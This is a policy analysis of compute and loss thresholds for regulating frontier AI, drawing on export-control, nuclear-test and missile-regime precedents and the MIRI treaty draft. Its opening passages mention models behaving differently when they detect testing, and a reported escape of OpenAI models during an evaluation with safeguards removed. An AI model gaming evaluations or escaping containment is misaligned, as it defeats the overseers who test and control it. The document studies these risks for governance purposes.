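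Using a capability threshold to decide which developers the rules cover is circular. To find out which developers exceed the threshold, someone must test their models, including those of the small developers the threshold is meant to spare. Developers could run the tests themselves, but a company that avoids new duties by scoring low has a reason not to look very hard for dangerous abilities. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

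The Hugging Face incident shows a more direct risk of requiring capability tests. OpenAI's models escaped during a capability evaluation for which the company had removed their safeguards to get an accurate result. The most informative hacking tests need a capable model with its filters off, so it would be unwise to require them of a small company that has no secure place to run them.

These problems are manageable if the law covers models that meet either the compute threshold or a capability test. A government institute could test models that anyone can download, starting with those that score unusually well on public benchmarks for their size. The EU's designation procedure gives it the legal power to do this. American law has no equivalent for models below 10^26, and adding one would address distilled models better than lowering the threshold tenfold. The drawback is less legal certainty,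 because a developer could not know before training whether the institute would later bring its model under the law.

### Limits on pre-training loss

Pachocki proposes a different approach, pacing development by pre-training loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal at length. Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in predicting text, and expects further transformative capabilities when models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. Developers could be allowed past the first limit once there is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

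If a company finds a way to reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, its training total falls but its position relative to a loss limit does not change. A loss limit would therefore hold up much better than a compute threshold as pre-training methods improved.

A test based on loss would have to be very precise. Cotra and colleagues fit a line to OpenAI's published figures and find that loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, compared with 0.022 a year before that. At the recent pace, OpenAI would go from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks, rather than the eleven months it would have taken at the earlier pace. A small measurement error could therefore determine whether a company had to stop.

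Companies also measure loss differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose one model splits a passage into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and another splits it into 1,600 with an average loss of 0.65. Both have a total loss of 1,040, so they predict the passage equally well, but the second appears much further ahead. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference.

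Choosing the text is harder. OpenAI uses material from its own codebase, which it cannot simply give to competitors. A company that had the test text could also train on it and spoil the measurement. An independent body would probably have to keep the text secret and run every company's model on it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made the most detailed assessment. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a simple version, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months, would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development. They note that developers could game it, for example by building a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would be very bad at predicting text that contains one. If one token in 300 contained a Z, and the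 model gave each a probability of one in a billion, those tokens alone would add about 0.07 to the average loss. That is more than three times the width of Pachocki's range, though the model would have lost almost nothing of value. An inspector would notice this trick, but subtler versions might be hard to distinguish from ordinary design choices.

Larsen and colleagues also list four problems that Pachocki acknowledges: the difficulty of comparing companies, the weak connection between loss and tests that people can act on, progress outside pre-training, and uncertainty about how low loss can go. Progress outside pre-training is the most serious problem for a law, because a company at the limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning. OpenAI made such improvements between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool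 but thinks that a complete system of limits would have to make up for its failure to capture this kind of progress.

Loss seems a poor replacement for compute in deciding who must file reports. A start-up can estimate compute by multiplying parameters by tokens, but it could not easily arrange a secret test for an unfinished model. Loss is better suited to a ceiling for a few large laboratories that already let outside assessors in.

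### Limits on compute used for research

A count of training operations excludes the experiments that lead to better methods, and those experiments may matter more than the final run. The concern behind California's newest proposals is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little human involvement. A company could make substantial progress toward this without training any single model above the legal threshold.

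California's November recommendations include a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. In December, Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced a more specific bill, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The bill would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories may devote to self-improvement, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. The laboratories would also file monthly safety reports, with independent verification.

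A percentage cap, unlike a fixed one, would let a company do more of this research as it adds chips. Under a 20 percent cap, a company with 100,000 chips could use 20,000 of them for this research, and 40,000 if it doubled its chips. The cap would also favour companies with many customers, because the computing they use to serve those customers would increase the amount of research they are allowed. Quarterly adjustments could offset some of this growth, but to set them well the office would need a forecast of each company's chip purchases. It would also need a measure of speed to identify the five fastest-moving laboratories, and that ranking could change between quarters.

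The hardest part of capping research compute is deciding what counts as research. A Claude model writing code for a customer is a finished product in use, but the same model writing code for Anthropic's researchers may be helping to build its successor. The chips perform the same kind of operations in both cases, so an inspector would need records of who requested the work and why. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how they allocate their compute and how much of their research is done by AI, and describes plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. Those records could support a cap, but the company would write the first version, and each team would have a reason to describe its experiments as product work.

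## How have technical numbers fared in earlier arms and export agreements?

Governments have written technical figures into arms and export agreements for more than fifty years, with mixed results. The United States raised its speed limit for exported computers almost a thousandfold in a decade, then stopped using the unit in which the limit was measured. But a 1974 limit on nuclear tests and a 1980s definition of dangerous missiles are still in use.

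### Computers: a limit that doubled every year

The closest precedent for a training-compute threshold is the American limit on computer exports. Officials feared that countries such as China and Russia would use fast computers to design nuclear weapons or break codes, so exporters needed a licence to sell them any machine above a certain speed. Engineers calculated this speed from the computer's design, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

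*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the limits from 1992. From 1996 the limit depended on the country, and the later rows of the table apply to a group that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

| Date of decision | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 (2,000 for military users) |
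| July 1999 | 12,300 (6,500 for military users) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian users |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

On average the limit doubled about once a year. It had to rise quickly to keep ordinary products exempt. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many desktops would have needed a licence under the 1996 limit.

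Officials based the limit on which computers would soon be widely available. In August 2000, manufacturers expected a machine of 26,000 MTOPS to reach that point early the next year, and the government set the limit at 28,000. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found this reasoning inadequate. A 1998 law required the president to justify each increase by examining foreign supply, every significant military use and the effect on national security. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the August justification covered only 22 of 172 known military applications that ran on computers up to the new limit.

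The auditors had similar complaints about the increase to 190,000 MTOPS, which the government began considering after a letter from a computer industry coalition. The White House expected ten companies to be selling machines of that speed by early 2002, but GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found only one that did. Computers at or below that speed met 98 percent of the Defense Department's needs, and a government study in 2001 had concluded that even 10,000 MTOPS would be significantly useful to China's nuclear weapons designers. Defense officials told the auditors that the level was "driven by the market" and by what the government thought it could control.

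#### Why officials gave up the unit

MTOPS depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out other influences on real performance, such as the time needed to fetch data from memory. Experts at a 1997 meeting sponsored by the Defense Department found that actual performance differed from the calculated figure by up to a factor of two.

Clusters were a bigger problem because the rule applied to individual machines, and a buyer could link many small, unlicensed computers into one large system. By 2000, engineers had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts, two and a half times the export limit. The State Department concluded that governments could no longer control high-performance computing effectively. GAO answered that clusters were hard to run without a manufacturer's software, so raising the limit would still give buyers something they had struggled to build. Both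 points seem right, since the limit no longer kept computing power from a determined government but did make that power less convenient to use.

President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls because there was no meaningful standard for them, but the 1998 law obliged him to keep them. The George W. Bush administration replaced the unit in April 2006. The new unit, adjusted peak performance, is a computer's rate of high-precision floating-point operations (64 bits or more) multiplied by a weight. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives a weight of 0.9 to vector processors, a specialised design valuable in weapons research, and 0.3 to all others. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, so an ordinary system reached it at 2.5 trillion operations per second and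 a vector system at about 0.83 trillion.

The 2006 formula better suited the military computing of the time. The bureau left out operations on shorter numbers because cheap multimedia chips did so many of them that they had inflated the old scores by up to a factor of two. Developers now train AI models mostly with those shorter formats, so the formula would leave out most of the computation. Governments have also raised the new limit several times since.

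The frequent changes strained cooperation between exporting countries. When the United States relaxed its limits in 1993, Japan objected and relaxed its own by less. After the United States raised its limit in 2002, other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates such controls, still had a limit of 28,000. American companies could then sell machines nearly seven times as fast as that limit without a licence.

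### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbids underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The two governments settled on that limit by bargaining.

Roland Timerbaev, a member of the Soviet delegation, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (Timerbaev, 2007) that the negotiators finished the text in about three weeks but left the threshold blank. Soviet weapons officials had wanted a scale that would allow one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and more at lower yields. The delegation dropped the idea partly because it would have needed stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept.

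Accounts differ on how the leaders settled on 150 kilotons. Timerbaev heard from an American official that the US military wanted 600 and that Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, lowered this to 200 and then 150. But van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, report that the US arms control agency recommended 75, that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and that Kissinger raised it because the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. They think the final figure was chosen mainly because it would interfere so little with American weapons work.

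Both countries had largely finished developing their most powerful warheads by then. They also had nearly two years before the limit took effect, which the United States used to test new designs at two to seven times the limit.

#### The quarrel over measurement

Seismologists estimate a test's yield from the strength of the waves it sends through the earth:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the site

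The values of A and B come from past explosions of known yield. The United States derived its values mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the wave. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so an explosion there looks larger than an equal one in Nevada. When seismologists applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965, they estimated 300 kilotons.

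In 1977 a US Air Force scientific panel accepted that yield estimates for Soviet tests needed a correction, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating the yields. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the correction had made illegal tests look legal, and noted that most of the suspicious tests were in a single area of Kazakhstan. An error in the correction for one site would inflate every estimate there, so that pattern fits the geological explanation just as well. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed the charges of cheating to a failure to allow properly for geology. Using the best estimate of the correction, van der Vink and Paine found that a few Soviet tests still appeared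 to exceed 150 kilotons, but by no more than random error would explain.

That random error was about a factor of two. If a country tested at exactly 150 kilotons, 95 percent of estimates would fall between 75 and 300. Some American officials told Congress that a test measured at 150 might therefore have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had only a 1 in 40 chance of registering at 150 or less, and an equal chance of registering above 600, so a government planning to cheat could not rely on the error to hide the violation. Seismologists could also reduce the error by combining independent measurements. Three types of wave, each uncertain by a factor of two, give a combined uncertainty of a factor of 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5.

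The Reagan administration preferred to measure yields on site, with a cable that the shock wave crushes as it expands. At a joint trial in Nevada in 1988, this method put an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit, while Soviet seismologists put it at 140. Neither government treated the test as a violation. The parties had already agreed to tolerate one or two slight, accidental breaches a year. The US Senate did not consent to the treaty until September 1990, after the two sides had negotiated new verification rules.

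The 150-kiloton limit survived partly because a kiloton is a fixed amount of energy and seismic stations around the world readily detect explosions of that size. Both governments also accepted that the measurements would be rough. The limit was easier to maintain because they had less and less reason to exceed it, since more accurate missiles needed smaller warheads and designers had learned to predict the yield of large weapons from smaller tests.

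### 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary arrangement that seven industrialised countries announced in 1987 and that now has 35 members. They agree to refuse, in nearly all cases, to export missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators, explained that a relatively unsophisticated nuclear weapon weighs about 500 kilograms, and that 300 kilometres is the strategic distance in the smallest regions where the regime's founders thought nuclear war likely (Spector 2018, *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*). This explanation links each number to a physical fact that changes slowly.

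The payload figure turned out to be too high for chemical and biological warheads, which can weigh less than 500 kilograms. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had designed such warheads for its missiles. The members kept the main definition but agreed to apply the same presumption against export to a missile of any size if they judged that the buyer meant to use it for weapons of mass destruction. They also required licences for all missiles with a range of 300 kilometres or more, even those with small payloads.

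Spector credits diplomacy based on the regime's standards with helping to end missile programmes in countries including Brazil, South Africa and Taiwan, though changes of government and the end of the Cold War also helped. That diplomacy did not stop the programmes of North Korea, Iran or Pakistan, none of which had joined the regime.

Drones have since made the definition look dated. A slow surveillance drone may be able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, although few armies would choose it to deliver a nuclear weapon. In 2018 the United States proposed looser rules for drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour. The regime decides by consensus, and some members still had not agreed after more than two years of talks. In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, Ford (2020), a senior State Department official, announced that the United States would apply the change to its own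 exports anyway. He argued that even the wisest standards can become outdated if they depend on fixed technical parameters.

The regime's figures have therefore lasted both because they were well chosen for ballistic missiles and because a few members can block changes to them.

### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear facilities to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. It plans these inspections around a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. The agency's safeguards glossary describes this as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture.

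A skilled designer needs less plutonium than the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms, and the US Department of Energy has since disclosed that 4 kilograms is enough in principle. In the 1990s Christopher Paine and Thomas Cochran urged the IAEA to lower its figure to 1 kilogram, but the agency has kept it at 8.

A lower figure would make inspections more expensive. A large reprocessing plant may extract 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel. If inspectors can measure that flow to within 1 percent, their uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. If a significant quantity were 1 kilogram, the same uncertainty would equal eighty of them, and inspectors would have to rely even more on cameras, seals and surprise visits.

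A rough figure is good enough for the IAEA because inspectors use it as a planning target. A country that secretly diverts 2 kilograms of fissile material from civilian use still breaks its safeguards agreement. A rough figure also works because plutonium can be weighed and every bomb needs a substantial amount of fissile material. Better designs have changed that amount by a small factor in the eight decades since Nagasaki.

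### Talks without a number

Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. They have spent much of that time debating what counts as autonomous and how much control humans should have over a weapon. Neither autonomy nor human control has a unit of measurement, so negotiators cannot compromise on a figure between two proposals the way Nixon and Brezhnev did.

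The convention held its Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. By the midpoint, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The convention has 128 parties (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), but it too works by consensus. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final document. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. An expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞 (2026, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*).

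Russia objected to negotiating at all, and a better definition would not have removed that objection. A measurable limit would, however, give the drafters something definite to bargain over. In 1974 both leaders wanted a treaty to show for their summit, and the number helped them reach agreement quickly once they had decided to agree.

### Where training compute fits

Like kilotons and kilograms, the operations counted in training compute are the same in any country and any year, apart from details such as number formats. Training compute also avoids the worst weakness of the old export limits. Buyers could get round MTOPS limits by linking many small machines, but a training total includes the work of every machine in the cluster. The count does not have to be exact. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent, and the United States and the Soviet Union observed the 150-kiloton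 limit for years even though yield estimates could be off by a factor of two.

Training-compute thresholds resemble MTOPS thresholds in what the number is supposed to indicate. Nuclear weapons need a certain minimum of plutonium, but nobody knows of a comparable minimum for the compute behind a dangerous AI capability. On most estimates, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of two to ten each year. If the plutonium needed for a bomb had fallen by a factor of three each year, 8 kilograms would have become about 300 grams after three years, and the IAEA could not have kept its 8-kilogram figure.

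Commercial pressure also pushes training thresholds upward, as it did export limits on computer speed. The US government kept raising those limits until they reached 19 times the speed its own experts considered useful to Chinese weapons designers. If a government raised a training threshold in the same way, it would exempt models that, because of better methods, were at least as capable as those it first set out to regulate.

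Members of the missile regime kept a simple number for most cases and gave themselves the power to act on dangerous missiles below it. The EU's power to designate AI models below 10^25 FLOP works in much the same way. Such a power makes an outdated number less harmful, but under a treaty, governments would have to agree on which models are dangerous.

They would also need to agree on when to change the figure. The United States twice raised its computer limits without its partners, and later could not persuade all of them to update the missile rules for drones. That delay was tolerable for the missile regime because nuclear warheads and the distances between countries had barely changed since 1987. With training compute, a few years of deadlock could leave a treaty figure ten or a hundred times too high for the capability it was meant to cover.

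## Which figures have been proposed for an international agreement?

No treaty in force limits the compute used to train AI models, and there is no public sign that any government had proposed a figure for such a treaty by early December 2026. The figures so far come from researchers and campaigners. The most detailed proposal, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one.

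### What governments have said

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and contains no compute figure. Documents from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 showed growing interest in thresholds for advanced AI. But *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which questioned 166 experts, notes that it remained unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them.

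Britain has the most active plan. Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham used his first speech at the United Nations, in September 2026, to promote global AI rules through the G20 group of large economies, an idea that President Trump rejects. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" there. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims for the compact: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

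None of these aims includes a number. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards, which could include one, before the G20 meets in Miami. A compute threshold would suit the second and third aims, because governments would have to specify which developers must report and admit outside experts.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions discussions in policy circles that suggest China may also be considering compute thresholds. A national threshold there would at least give Chinese and Western negotiators a common unit.

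### The MIRI draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, until it can be built safely. They believe this could take decades. A closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction.

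The draft has three compute figures:

- Nobody may start a new training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs permission in advance and takes place under monitoring.
- Developers may post-train models that existed before the agreement, but only with runs of up to 10^23 FLOP.

At the chip price used earlier, these amounts of compute cost about $1.4 million, $14,000 and $140,000 respectively. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times the 10^24 limit, and training Grok-3 took about 460 times the limit, by Epoch's estimate. Operations count at their raw number or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not lower its total by choosing a different number format.

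If a training run needed permission, the developer's government would have to give a new technical body supervised access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. A French university that wanted to train a model with $20,000 of chip time would therefore need the consent of both the American and Chinese governments. The run could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities.

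The technical body could make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its head considers safe. Some of these exceptions could allow runs above 10^24 FLOP. This reverses the priorities of Biden's order, which set a lower threshold for biological models than for general ones. The MIRI draft is concerned with superintelligence, and a model that works only with proteins is unlikely to lead to that, even if it might help someone design a pathogen.

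#### Models that already exist

People could keep using every model trained before the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many have public parameters, so no government could recall them, but governments could prevent large modifications to them.

The limit of 10^23 FLOP would still allow a useful amount of reinforcement learning. Training on a million problems, as in the earlier example, would take 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP and break the limit, but training on 390,000 would be legal. Developers would be improving existing models much stronger than any new one they could train. The articles on training also don't specify whether successive runs on the same model count together toward the limit. Inspectors could refuse a suspicious series of runs, but a run below 10^22 FLOP would not need their approval.

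#### Who could change the figures

The head of the technical body could change a figure immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council's only members at first would be the United States and China, each with a veto over any decision. Two governments can agree faster than the 35 members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, but if they disagreed about an urgent reduction, it would lapse within a month.

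### Why the limit is so far below the frontier

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains how MIRI arrived at its compute figures. MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but a developer learns that only after training, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous model, so the thresholds limit compute instead.

They want a low limit mainly because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and they compare the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. Scaling laws can forecast a larger model's loss, but only if methods and data quality stay fixed, and someone would still have to work out what that loss means for the model's abilities. They also think current models may be close to some dangerous abilities, including automated AI research.

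They describe their figures as two gambles. The first is that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement begins. The second is that 10^22 FLOP is not enough even with methods discovered later in breach of the agreement's ban on certain AI research. Inspectors would check the methods used in every declared run above 10^22 FLOP, so a developer with a forbidden method would have to stay below that figure or hide the run.

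The hundredfold gap between the two figures is therefore a safety margin in case the research ban fails. If secret research kept reducing compute needs threefold a year, it would use up that margin in about four years. At sixfold a year, it would take a little over two and a half years.

#### Progress before the treaty starts

MIRI expected the agreement to begin one or two years after the proposal and wanted to leave room for progress in training methods before then. If the efficiency of those methods triples each year, a run at the 10^24 FLOP limit would by then be equivalent to a run of 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP using the methods of late 2025.

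The limit was originally a third of DeepSeek-V3's compute, but the first of those years has now passed, and at the threefold rate that margin is gone. Negotiators who wanted the same margin today would have to start with a limit of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Progress can also come in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the Transformer alone cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at the average rate.

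#### Detection favours a higher limit

A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 on 1,000 chips. MIRI gave this little weight. Instead, its draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s using 8-bit numbers at half their maximum speed would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10^24. Their owner could easily exceed the monitoring threshold in secret but would struggle to reach the threshold for the ban. MIRI admits that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find clusters this small.

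Some past treaties set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required its members to scrap dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty led the United States and the Soviet Union each to retire more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. The MIRI draft would require less, since nobody would have to delete a model. This makes it easier to accept, but it offers little protection if an existing model is dangerous.

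### Why a ceiling needs a larger margin than a trigger

If a dangerous model turns out to need less compute than lawmakers expected, they can lower a reporting trigger before the next one. A ceiling meant to prevent superintelligence gets no second attempt if its authors are right about the danger. It has to be low enough to work even if the most pessimistic plausible estimate is correct, and to keep working until governments next revise it:

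ceiling = lowest plausible danger point ÷ (efficiency gains before the next revision × gains from outside training)

Suppose governments think a capability will most likely appear at 10^27 FLOP but could appear at 10^26. They expect to need three years to agree on a new figure, and they expect efficiency to improve threefold in each of those years, a factor of 27 in total. They also allow a factor of four for longer reasoning at inference. The ceiling is therefore 10^26 ÷ (27 × 4), or about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. These inputs are invented, but they show how a figure like MIRI's can follow from fairly ordinary assumptions. With the same beliefs, governments could reasonably set a reporting trigger at 10^26, a tenth of the compute at which they think the capability will most likely appear, and lower it as they learned more.

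Within a single agreement, the threshold that triggers inspection has to be below the ceiling on training compute, so that inspectors see a run before it reaches the forbidden level. In the MIRI draft, the trigger is 10^22 FLOP and the ceiling is 10^24 FLOP.

A ceiling also depends much more on other countries than a reporting rule does, because a reporting rule gives a government useful information even if no other country has one. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A halt by the United States and China without wider enforcement would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

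### Is 10^24 too low?

One reader of the draft argued that the largest training runs, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, had not caused a catastrophe, so an agreement could safely allow less powerful ones. The reader proposed letting people keep 64 unmonitored H100s instead of 16. Even if methods became ten times more efficient, those chips would need about 50 years to match one of those runs.

This argument has the advantage of using evidence from real models, but that evidence covers only the methods of the time and the ways people have used the models so far. The MIRI limit of 10^24 is 500 times lower than 5 × 10^26, and threefold progress each year would use up that margin in less than six years. For an agreement meant to last decades, the margin is too small if research continues and may be much larger than necessary if research stops. The disagreement about 10^24 is therefore largely about whether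 a ban on AI research would work.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such bans are normally a bad idea, but they do not think a compute limit can work without one. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, supports this view in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which catalogues 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each. The study suggests that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow such innovation much.

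Another objection, raised by a reader in a comment on MIRI's explanation of the figures, is that existing legal thresholds may reflect what was politically feasible more than any analysis of safety. MIRI would have to persuade governments that the danger is imminent to justify a limit far below any regulator's. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not exist yet and suggest starting with transparency measures and building up to the full agreement.

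The draft suggests conditions for lifting the limits, such as a multi-year record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), but leaves the details open. Some critics say it has no exit plan. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an agreement that stops training without destroying chips leaves a growing stock of computing power, which could make progress extremely fast if the agreement collapsed.

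The draft also puts few restrictions on inference with existing models. Ord's example of a 600-fold gain from heavy inference started from a model at exactly 10^24 FLOP, the draft's limit. Scher and colleagues warn that governments would have to control inference as well as training once AI could substantially automate AI development. In November 2026, METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which suggests that AI may be close to that point. Negotiators could not assume that the training limits in a 2025 draft were still enough.

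### Other proposals

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, describe a "pause button", a set of controls on chips that would stop training above a critical threshold. The paper does not choose a threshold, but cites 10^25 FLOP as a figure that regulatory proposals often use as an "initial ceiling". Crossing that figure only triggers closer scrutiny, whereas a pause button would need a ceiling that training could not exceed.

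Their plan for updating the number is more useful. An expert panel would regularly give models a broad set of tests and revise the threshold when a model reached a given score with less compute than before. If a score that once took 10^25 FLOP now took 4 × 10^24, for example, the panel could lower the threshold in the same proportion. The threshold would also include a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

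Campaigners have written similar treaty plans. The preamble of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* states that nobody should create human-level AI until the international community is confident of controlling it. In Anthony Aguirre's plan, *Keep the Future Human*, an international agency and the member states would agree on compute limits, and the states would then make those limits legally binding. Training runs below the limits but above a lower threshold might have to meet international standards.

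The AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to slow AI development together. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its proposals for American regulation would limit how companies divide their computing power, and it considers them broadly suitable for an international agreement. A company might have to use at least 70 percent to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for making its models more capable.

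| Proposal | Figure | Type | What happens above it | Who would set it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, new models | 10^24 FLOP | Ceiling | Ban, with exceptions | Negotiators, then the technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes |
| MIRI draft, post-training of existing models | 10^23 FLOP | Ceiling | Ban | The same |
| MIRI draft, monitoring | 10^22 FLOP | Trigger, with a permit | Inspectors must approve and may monitor the run | The same |
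| Pause button | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | Trigger, though called a ceiling | Closer scrutiny | Regulators, advised by an expert panel |
| Keep the Future Human | Limits agreed with member states | Ceiling, possibly with a lower trigger | Member states enforce the limit by law | An international agency and member states |
| AI Futures Project | 5 percent of a company's compute left for improving models | Ceiling on a share | Breach of the rules, which auditors inside the company would detect | The US government, or the parties to an agreement |

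The last proposal would permit much larger models than MIRI's would. A company with 100,000 H100s could use 5,000 of them for one year-long training run and reach 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP at the speed used earlier, 63 times the MIRI limit. The run could grow in later years as the company bought more chips.

The two groups also accept different amounts of risk. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. The AI Futures Project's preferred rule for the United States would limit the risk each company creates, for example to 1 percent a month. For three companies over about a year and a half, that comes to roughly a 40 percent chance of AI permanently taking control. The group calls this enormously high but thinks it may be the best the United States can do while staying ahead of China. An international agreement could aim for a lower risk because it would control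 the other competitors too.

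## Could a treaty figure be verified and kept useful?

Inspectors could probably check a ceiling of around 10^26 FLOP in countries that let them in, although much of the equipment they would need does not exist yet. The 10^24 ceiling in MIRI's draft is much harder to check. About 1,000 H100s can reach it in a month, and a building that holds them looks much like a hospital or an office block from outside. A ceiling meant to hold capability constant must fall every year, so violations get cheaper and harder to detect.

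### From a count of chips to a total for one model

An inspector in a data centre can count the chips, measure the electricity they draw and ask for records of what they did. The basic sum is

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × running time.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies work out each customer's total this way and report it to the US Bureau of Industry and Security twice a year, with billing records as evidence.

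The hard part is estimating utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts it anywhere from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the workload and how well engineers have tuned it. At between 1 and 90 percent utilisation, a site with 10,000 H100s could perform from about 2.6 × 10^23 to 2.3 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. Power readings narrow the range, but the energy an operation takes varies with the number format, the temperature and how much data the chip moves.

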